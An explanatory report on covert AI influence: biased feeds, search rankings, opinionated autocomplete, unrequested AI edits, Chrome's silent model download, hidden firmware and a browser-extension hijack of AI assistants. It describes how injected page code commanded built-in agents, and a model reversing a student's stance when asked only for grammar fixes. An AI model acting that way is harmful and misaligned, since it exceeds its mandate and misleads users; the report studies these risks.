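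After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

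When asked whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing, though this figure includes the control groups, whose feeds were not reordered. Others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. All the participants knew they were in an experiment, so an ordinary user would have even less reason to suspect anything.

The company might not notice either. The reranking had no statistically significant effect on how often people visited, how long they stayed or how much they shared, so a platform that tracked only those numbers could make its users more hostile to one another without seeing any change. It could probably also demote hostile posts without losing much engagement.

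For comparison, a single chatbot conversation moved political opinions by about nine points in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The scales measure different things, but a feed seems to have much less influence per hour of attention. The feed's advantage is that people return to it daily, without having to seek out a political discussion.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own feed algorithm, unmodified. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Roughly three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and off separately.

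| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects are in percentage points. All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. This is compatible with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, because they changed the amount of one specific kind of post, while Gauthier and colleagues swapped one whole feed for another.

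The algorithmic feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed and more posts from political activists. News organisations accounted for 11% of its posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. They would have continued to see those accounts in a chronological feed, which may explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little. If so, a ranking system can continue to influence people after they stop using it, so turning it off is only a partial remedy.

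Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study differed from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The effects also seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, and X has rebuilt its algorithm since 2023.

### The Meta studies of 2020

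Before these experiments, the main evidence suggested that feed ranking did not change political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The change greatly altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments, including one that reduced posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

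Critics questioned what the comparison had measured, because Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The "normal" feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual. Gauthier and colleagues note more generally that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

Even if the Meta results are correct, they don't show that the algorithm had no influence. They measure what happens when people who are used to an algorithmic feed stop using it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Leaving the platform altogether has had more effect: in a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook became less politically polarised. Nobody has yet tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had been doing without it.

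### The order of search results

Search engines rank pages much as feeds rank posts, and people tend to trust the top results. Epstein and Robertson (2016), in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, summarise experiments they published in 2015. Putting pages that favoured one candidate at the top shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some demographic groups.

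These percentages are relative increases in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 people preferred that candidate beforehand, a 39% shift would bring the number to about 70, not 89.

In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people used a mock search engine to read about two candidates in an Australian election. Only 8.6% of those who saw a biased ranking showed any awareness of it, according to the original paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* for a US Senate committee. On average, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. The researchers could make the bias even harder to spot by placing a page that favoured the other candidate among the top results.

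A warning was more useful than noticing the bias unaided. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment as part of a series with 3,600 participants from 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%. An alert that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. The shift was eliminated only when the ranking alternated between pages that favoured each candidate. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, however, telling people that AI had written a message made no measurable difference. The search alerts probably did more because people learned from them which way the results leaned and had somewhere else to look, further down the page. But somebody must detect the bias before such an alert can be shown.

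Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, also found the effect on three topics other than elections, among 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinions about them. But Epstein led or co-led all these studies, so an unconnected team should replicate them. The participants also knew little about the subject and had only one source of information, while real voters have many. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they are not evidence that Google or any other search engine has used one.

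### Language models inside the feed

The ranking model that X released in January 2026 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The ranking model uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to produce the probabilities in step 4. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system. A separate service, Grox, analyses the posts themselves to detect spam, categorise them and enforce X's policies.

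Because of this change, the published code reveals less. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, notes that earlier versions openly singled out Musk's posts and distinguished Republican posts from Democratic ones. Any such preference would now be in the trained model, where a reader of the code cannot find it. Wiedemann believes the model has learned to favour angry and populist posts because they attract reactions. That is plausible, but X has not published the full model or its training data, so outsiders cannot check it directly. The May release includes a small pre-trained version that anyone can run, which helps explain how the system works but not what it shows a particular person. Musk promised to publish updated code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but more frequent code releases would still not show what the full model has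 learned.

A ranking model can get better at predicting which posts will make people stop scrolling without giving them a feed they would choose, because stopping at a post does not show that someone is glad to have seen it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter's earlier engagement ranking amplified hostility towards political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* describes a newer study of X, in which the feed moved further from users' stated values as the algorithm became better at reading their behaviour.

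Language models also make it practical to rank posts by what they mean. A traditional recommender mostly infers what a post is like from who reacts to it. Piccardi and colleagues' extension analyzed the text of the posts and reordered the feed by the attitudes they expressed, with a delay of about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. A platform could use the same method to demote threats of violence or criticism of its owner. The posts near the top would still be written by real people, so users could not tell from reading them which kind of post the platform had demoted.

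## Text suggestions and silent edits

A feed selects from what other people have written, while a writing tool alters the user's own text, which then goes out under the user's name. When Dana accepts a suggested ending for her email, the recipient cannot tell which part she typed.

### How a suggestion reaches the page

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built a text-suggestion tool like those in Gmail and Outlook. When a writer stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the tool sent the draft to a language model, GPT-3. A continuation started to appear in grey about a second and a half after the pause began. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

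The server added two lines to the draft before sending it to the model, and the writer saw neither. The first was an instruction to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. The second was a reminder placed just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow a writer who argued strongly for the other side. These lines gave the tool an opinion without any retraining.

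### Effects on the text and on the writer

In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without an assistant, some with one that favoured social media, and some with one that criticised it. Separate judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People without an assistant argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good and in 38% that it is bad. Having an assistant made people about twice as likely to argue for the view it favoured in any given sentence.

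The participants then answered a survey about their own views. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the writers' stated beliefs by about 0.2.

Convenience explains part of that gap. Participants earned $1.50 however long they took, and those who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the posts that most favoured the assistant's side. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also wrote posts that favoured it. Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

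The 2023 study covered one topic and had no reliable record of what people thought beforehand. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both problems in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the shift.

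In the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received biased suggestions, this time from GPT-4, shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not shift. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

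### Suggestions that people reject

Roughly 30% of participants in the first of these experiments accepted none of the suggested text, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. But people who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the suggestions more than average, which would tend to hide an effect.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation for how a rejected suggestion can still influence a writer. They interviewed 19 people while showing each one a replay of their writing session with an opinionated assistant. When a suggestion appeared, many stopped working out what to say and started judging whether they agreed with it. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".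 Others argued against suggestions they disliked, so the tool still determined what they wrote about.

The interviewees still felt in control, because they could always delete what they had accepted. One recognised that the post had drifted from a neutral start, but said, "I have my free will, I hope." The writers could not control which ideas the tool offered, only whether to accept them.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions. The more often the assistant's suggestions mentioned a topic, the more likely the post was to include it, even after allowing for text the writer had accepted directly.

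The three studies share several authors, and two use the same sessions. The evidence that suggestions change beliefs would be stronger if some of it came from an unrelated group.

### Warnings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote that the suggestions would be biased, and told others right after they wrote. Neither message reduced the shift. A writer who learns that a suggestion is biased has already read it and has no neutral alternative on the screen, unlike the searchers whom Epstein and colleagues alerted to a biased ranking. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better.

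Describing the tool's values may make people more selective. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants saw an overview of an AI's values and then wrote with short suggestions from GPT-4o. The overview reduced their reliance on the AI. This may not protect their opinions, because the opinions of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted.

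Mor Naaman, who worked on all three of the earlier studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. He hasn't tested this habit as a remedy, but it fits the interviewees' accounts, in which the suggestions could most easily influence people who had not yet decided what to say.

### Edits that go further than the request

Many people write a draft and then ask an AI system to tidy it up. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Sometimes they told the models to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, reversed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

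The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some changes beyond grammar. But when the students revised their essays using the same comments, they changed the meaning less and in many different directions. The models moved the essays in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars.

AI writing assistance may also change a reader's impression of the writer. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own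 63% of the time. Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

| How the writer or text came across | Change with AI (0–100 scale) | How acceptable writers found such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The distortions were about half as large when the model had a full paragraph to work from. In a follow-up, a pop-up warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues also generated several versions and used trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity by about 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A vendor that judges its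 product by how often people accept its text would therefore have a reason to leave the distortion in.

These results seem to conflict with a small trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which people who relied heavily on AI were more likely to write essays that took no side. The results may differ because Röttger's writers had always given the model their position, whereas someone who simply asks for an essay on whether money brings happiness will probably get a balanced one.

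Undeclared AI most clearly affects the reader here, since the writer knows about the tool. In further tests by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones did. The advantage came from the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and the researchers found no significant difference where it had changed little.

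### Edits nobody requested

In 2025, YouTube altered some creators' videos, though they had not asked for any editing. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) describes sharper creases in clothing, skin that looked smoother or more textured, and ears that sometimes warped. The musician Rhett Shull showed that one of his videos looked different on YouTube than on Instagram. Another musician, Rick Beato, noticed that a clip from one of his interviews looked as if it had been filtered.

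PPC Land's *YouTube secretly uses AI to enhance videos without creator consent* quotes Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, as saying that the experiment used "traditional machine learning technology to unblur, denoise, and improve clarity". YouTube stressed that this was not generative AI. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, called the wording an attempt to obscure the use of AI and pointed out that machine learning is a branch of AI.

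Woolley is right about the terms, but the company's distinction has some merit, because a filter that sharpens an image is much less likely to change what a speaker appears to say than a system that generates new footage. Still, the creators' main complaint was that YouTube had altered their work without asking, and that complaint applies to either type of model. After weeks of criticism, YouTube said it was building an opt-out, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. An opt-out helps only creators who know about the editing, and viewers would still not know which videos YouTube had altered.

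Google has also rewritten news headlines, where a small edit can make a true statement false. It started with Discover, its article feed for smartphones. Ars Technica had published a story warning readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, to be priced like a console. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* reports that Google replaced the headline with "Steam Machine price revealed", which was wrong. Google called the test small and reclassified it as a feature the next month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search*.

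In March 2026, news outlets found rewritten headlines in Google's ordinary search results. Jungco (2026) notes in *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines* that some had lost context or changed meaning. Google again described the rewriting as a limited experiment. In CJR's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* (2026), Shelby Blackley, who manages search strategy in The Athletic's newsroom, complained of a loss of control. By late June, Google had also started replacing some publishers' links in Discover with AI-written summaries of several related stories, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*.

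A reader who sees a false headline above a newspaper's name will probably blame the newspaper. Readers who open the article will see the original headline, but those who only skim the results have no reason to check. The newspaper's staff can spot the change more easily because they know what they wrote.

### Compared with a chatbot

The case for treating writing tools as more dangerous than chatbots is that people may remember an argument as their own if they typed it or pressed tab to accept it. If they had heard it from a chatbot, they could later recall the source and discount the argument. This is plausible, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared writing suggestions with a list of arguments, not with a conversation, so their results can't show whether suggestions persuade more than chatbots do.

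Half a point on a scale from one to five is an eighth of the scale's length, or about 12 points out of 100. That is close to the shifts of 9 to 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after chatbot conversations. The questions and topics differed, so this rough comparison supports only the conclusion that deliberately biased suggestions can have an effect of the same order of magnitude.

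The writing experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts. It might fade as fast as the effect of the chatbot conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, or daily use of suggestions might renew it. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. Autocomplete could do that only if the shift in people's opinions on an issue lasted until polling day and changed how they voted, and the experiments didn't test either condition.

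The choice of topics is a weaker objection now than in 2023, when Jakesch and colleagues deliberately avoided a subject on which people had entrenched views. The later study included the death penalty, about which many Americans have firm opinions, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift in views appeared across all the study's topics.

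A bigger difference from everyday use is the strength of the bias. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the side it was instructed to take. Ordinary tools have no such instruction, and most of what they complete is routine. For political influence, N in the formula harm = N × e × T is therefore the number of people who use the tool to write about politics that day, which is far smaller than the number who have it switched on. However, a company that wanted to promote a product or policy could add such an instruction, and Röttger and colleagues found that popular models make opinions look more extreme even without one.

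T could be very long because a writer has no copy of the sentence she would have written without the suggestion, whereas Shull had another copy of his video and Ars Technica had its own headline. Jakesch and colleagues could measure the influence because they logged every suggestion and keystroke and had a control group that wrote alone. The maker of a commercial writing tool could run the same comparison, but its users could not.

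## AI in background software and firmware

AI that runs in the background may show the user nothing, unlike a writing tool, which displays its suggestions on the screen. It can also end up on a machine whose owner never decided to install it.

### How it gets onto a machine

Automatic updates are probably the most common way for undeclared AI to get onto a device. Browsers and operating systems update themselves because many people would otherwise put it off and stay open to attacks that newer versions prevent. But an update can also contain a new feature or an AI model, and the owner usually can't install the security fixes without the rest.

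Installing a program can also install a second component. Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome silently downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission* describes an earlier claim by the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chatbot app, had added a connection to several web browsers without asking, including five browsers he had not installed. He said the connection came back if a user removed it. Attackers can also install components this way, as when a tampered update to the coding assistant Cline installed an AI agent on developers' machines.

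Other AI is switched on by default in products that people did choose. Microsoft planned this in 2024 for Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so users can search them later. The company made Recall opt-in after security researchers objected.

Devices also come with preinstalled software. In *Bloatware in Aftermarket Auto Parts*, Schneier (2026) passes on the story of a Honda Civic owner who bought a cheap replacement for the car's built-in screen and used Claude to examine its software. It included a call recorder, location services from the Chinese company Baidu, and a voice assistant that used about a third of the processing power even when idle, though that doesn't show what the assistant was doing. Schneier was more interested in the fact that an ordinary owner could now do this kind of inspection with AI's help.

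### What each layer can reach

The possible harm depends heavily on where a component runs. The details vary between devices, but the usual pattern is this:

| Layer | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| App | Its own data, and whatever the user allows, such as photos or the microphone | What appears inside the app |
| Browser | Every page the user opens and everything typed into it | Any page, before the user sees it |
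| Operating system | Files, keystrokes, the screen and the memory of other programs | Nearly anything on the machine |
| Firmware | Whatever passes through the part it runs | How that part behaves, and sometimes the operating system as it starts |

The first row describes a phone, but desktop programs traditionally have wider access, often to all of the user's files. A chatbot on a website normally receives only what people type or upload, so a weak model in the operating system could read far more about someone than the most capable chatbot does.

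### Chrome's 4 GB download

In April 2026 Hanff ran an automated privacy audit of 100 websites in Google's Chrome browser. Software opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile (the folder that holds one user's settings and data) for the audit, and nobody had ever used a keyboard or mouse in it. On 29 April, while cleaning up his disk, he found 4 GB of AI model files in the profile. He published his findings in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*.

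The main file, weights.bin, contained Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. It is an *on-device model*, meaning that it runs on the user's own machine and not on a company's servers. Apple's macOS keeps a log of every file that a program creates, changes or deletes, and Hanff used it to reconstruct what had happened on 24 April:

1. At 16:38:54, Chrome created a folder for the model.
2. At 16:47:22, Chrome began unpacking the model, together with a list of revoked security certificates and another routine update.
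3. At 16:53:22, Chrome moved the model to its final location.

The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds, while the audit software kept visiting websites. Hanff then compared the macOS log with three other records on the same computer.

| Record | Kept by | What Hanff found in it |
|---|---|---|
| File log | macOS | When the files appeared and moved |
| Profile data | Chrome | The same model version, and one attempt to validate it |
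| Feature flags | Chrome | Background download of the model switched on |
| Updater log | Google's updater | A 7 MB control file, downloaded on 20 April |

Google's software produced three of these four separate records. The updater log is also older than the profile and lists only the control file, which directs Chrome to the model. The macOS log is the strongest evidence because Chrome cannot edit it. The other three are still useful because Google had no reason to invent a download that would embarrass it.

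All four came from one computer and one investigator, but other people found the same file. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes finding it on a Mac, and CyberInsider mentions reports from Windows and Linux users.

### What starts the download

Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a device runs low on resources. In February 2026 the company had begun rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff had written that home users would have to change Chrome's experimental settings or uninstall the browser, but Engadget noted that he seemed to have missed the switch.

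Like YouTube's opt-out, the switch helps only people who know about it. Hanff also noticed that a single rollout flag controls both the background download and the settings page where users can refuse it. He concluded that the download begins before anyone can refuse. The flag shows only that the download and the settings page arrive together, but hardly anyone would open that page in time.

According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome normally downloads the model the first time a web page calls one of the browser's AI functions, such as its summariser. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and then chooses a larger or smaller version. But in new profiles with scam detection active, a page can trigger the download just by checking whether the AI is available.

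This exception might explain Hanff's result, because his profile was a day old and was being used to visit one site after another. The flags he found suggest instead that Chrome started the download without any request from a page. In either case, the user doesn't decide whether the download happens. Google revised the documentation in November 2026, so it may not describe how Chrome worked in April.

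It is also unclear whether deleting the model keeps it off a device. According to Google's documentation, Chrome doesn't download the model again after removing it until there is a new request. But when Engadget's reporter deleted the folder by hand, the file was back within minutes. The documented rule may cover only Chrome's own removals, or something may have requested the model again.

Checking once is not enough either. The reporter found no file on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop, but one appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. Free space also matters. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google's help page now asked for about 20 GB, although the model still took up about 4 GB.

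### Storing a model and using it

A model file is a long list of numbers. It can't read an email or change a setting until a program loads it and gives it some input. Downloading the file therefore uses the owner's data and storage, but having it on a disk doesn't expose anything. The download can still be a considerable burden for people on metered connections, for whom Hanff says 4 GB is roughly a month's allowance. He also estimates that sending the file to 500 million devices would emit about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but Google does not publish the number of devices, so the 500 million is a guess.

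Once a program runs a model, what the model reads, where its results go and who can call it all matter. Running the model locally is better for privacy because a scam detector, for example, can check a page without sending its text to a server. It also makes the AI harder for outsiders to detect, since there may be no network traffic to show that it was used.

TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that once Chrome has the model, any website with an encrypted connection can run it without a consent prompt, a usage indicator or a rate limit. TrendAI sells security products, so it has an interest in such warnings, but Google's documentation also describes web pages calling the model. For example, a shop's website could run the model on a visitor's computer to classify the questions she types. The model would process only what the page gave it, so this wouldn't give the shop access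 to her files, but she would have no sign that AI was in use.

The AI that Chrome's users can see, an "AI Mode" button in the address bar, sends questions to Google's servers and does not use the local model. Hanff worries that people who learn about the model file on their disk will wrongly assume their questions stay on their computer too.

A file's size is a poor guide to its risk. The file that Hanff says Claude Desktop added to each browser was about 350 bytes, less than a ten-millionth the size of Chrome's model. But by his account it prepared the way for an outside program to control the browser, which could do more damage than an unused model. People found Chrome's model largely because it was big. Windows users noticed their disks filling up, and reports had circulated in forums for over a year before Hanff's test. A spam filter of a few megabytes would probably have gone unnoticed.

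### Whether Chrome needed consent

That Privacy Guy argues that the download broke Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent to store information on a user's device unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Hanff says Chrome works without the model and nobody had requested a service that needs it. He also alleges breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, partly because Chrome examined his hardware to decide whether to send him the model.

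Google could reply that protection from scams is part of the browser people asked for. Chrome stores many other files without asking separately, including the list of revoked certificates that arrived alongside the model, and few people would want to approve each one. This defence is weaker for writing help, because people can browse safely without it. Hanff's view is a professional opinion, and a court or regulator would have to decide what counts as "strictly necessary".

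He also proposes that Chrome ask for permission the first time someone uses a feature that needs the model. That would work well for writing help but less well for scam detection, because the people who most need scam detection may be the least likely to turn it on.

### An extension that took over built-in assistants

Many browsers now include a declared AI assistant, but users may not know who is giving it instructions. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how Forever Security, a security company, used one browser extension to take over the AI features in four browsers and in Claude in Chrome, which is itself an extension.

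The products have a similar design. The AI runs on the company's servers and sends commands to a component inside the browser, which can, for example, view the screen, open files or click links. To block unauthorized commands, the component accepts them only from one trusted web page, such as Gemini's. An extension cannot command the component directly, but it can change web pages, so Forever Security's extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and sent commands from there. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

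The extension should have been able to change only web pages, but in Chrome it could read files on the computer, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone. In the other four products it could direct the AI agent, and in Perplexity's Comet it could also read files.

This was a demonstration, and the victim would have to install the malicious extension first. Google fixed the problem in Chrome in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed it in Edge in July. The findings for the other three products come from Forever Security's own account. The vendors paid the company about $20,000 in rewards.

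### Apps that change after review

An app store's review can miss undeclared AI. In November 2026, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites, many of which offered harmless services while hiding tools for making sexual deepfakes. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) lists language tutoring, workout coaching and pet photo editing among the disguises. After installation, an app contacted a server that determined which version the user saw. One trigger for the hidden version seemed to be installing the app straight after clicking an explicit advertisement on a Meta platform.

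Apple said the apps followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps load. Examining the apps themselves would have been of limited use, because the hidden interface came from a server. The image generator probably ran on a server too, so the apps may not have contained a model.

林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, reports that the research group AI Forensics examined one such app's code and traced related apps through data on their websites. The group found records of 444 apps, though not all were available at once. On 11 September, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's App Store. The group also found more than 84,000 advertisements since January that matched the network's pattern. Apple removed 19 of the apps, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) also reported. Meta said it had acted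 against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the network.

People who clicked on an explicit advertisement knew what the app was for. The AI was undeclared to the reviewers, to people who only wanted to edit ordinary pictures and, most seriously, to the people whose photographs others uploaded. No notice inside the app could have reached this last group, because they had never installed it.

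### Why firmware is hard to inspect

Firmware is stored in chips on a computer's main board and in parts such as the disk and the network card. Reading it may require the manufacturer's tools or a device attached to the chip. The code is machine code, sometimes encrypted, and differs between products. Antivirus software runs in the operating system and may rely on the firmware to supply a copy of its own code for scanning, so tampered firmware can supply a clean copy instead. Manufacturers sign their updates cryptographically, but a valid signature only confirms who issued an update and doesn't show what the update does.

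Firmware can also reinstall software after the owner removes it. In 2015, owners of some Lenovo computers found that a Lenovo program returned even after they wiped the disk and reinstalled Windows. The firmware contained a copy, and Windows has a startup feature that runs a program supplied by the firmware. Lenovo later issued updates to remove the program.

Memory limits the AI that firmware can contain. The main firmware chip in a PC often holds 16 or 32 megabytes, and the size of a model in bytes is roughly:

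size = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-megabyte chip could hold a model with 64 million parameters if it held nothing else. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 124 million. Chrome's 4 GB file is about 125 times the chip's capacity. Much smaller models do fit. A few hundred kilobytes can be enough for a model that classifies signals, such as a spoken wake word or an unusual vibration in a motor, but a model that small can't plan or write.

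The limit is looser in televisions, routers and car screens, where manufacturers often call all the built-in software "firmware", including a full operating system. Any device with a network connection can also send data to a larger model elsewhere and act on the reply.

None of the well-known cases of malicious firmware involves an AI agent. LoJax, which the security company ESET described in 2018, is a conventional program that hides in the motherboard's firmware and reinstalls spying software on the disk. The lack of known AI cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because few people examine firmware. But attackers also have little reason to fit an agent into a small chip. If they control the firmware, they can use it to install the agent in the operating system, where it has far more memory.

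### Boeing's MCAS

The clearest example of harm from undeclared automation in a device is Boeing's 737 MAX, whose MCAS software followed fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to adjust the tail automatically and push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

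Boeing left MCAS, the 737 MAX's faulty flight-control software, out of the pilots' training and did not explain it in their manual. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the company had wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, because that cost would have made the aircraft harder to sell.

People can sometimes stop a system they have never heard of if they can switch off the part it controls. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air aircraft caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew did not know MCAS existed, but they switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The next day, the same fault occurred on the same aircraft, operating as flight 610 with a different crew. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

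Boeing described MCAS to airlines in November 2018, about 18 months after the first passenger flights. This disclosure did not prevent the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157 people. Its pilots used the same cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they struggled to move the tail by hand, and they turned the motor back on. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and limited how often it could activate.

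Investigators could work out what had happened because the flight recorder logged the automatic commands separately from the pilots'. Few household devices keep a comparable record, and even fewer keep one that an independent investigator can read.

### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

In May 2025, Reuters reported that people who take apart electrical equipment to check its security had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. Many inverters have a documented internet connection for maintenance, and power companies restrict it with firewalls. An extra cellular radio could bypass the firewall and, in principle, let someone switch inverters off or change their settings remotely.

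Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers, and could not establish how many devices were involved. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them. For instance, a manufacturer might use the same circuit board in several products, including some that don't need the radio on it. The report described no attack on the grid using the devices, and nothing in it suggested that they contained AI.

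If the firmware used a hidden radio to reach an AI model on a distant server, the device's memory limit would no longer protect the owner. The owner's network records would not show the traffic, because it would travel over the mobile network. The inspectors found the inverter radios by opening the equipment, which is slow and expensive, and few owners would do it.

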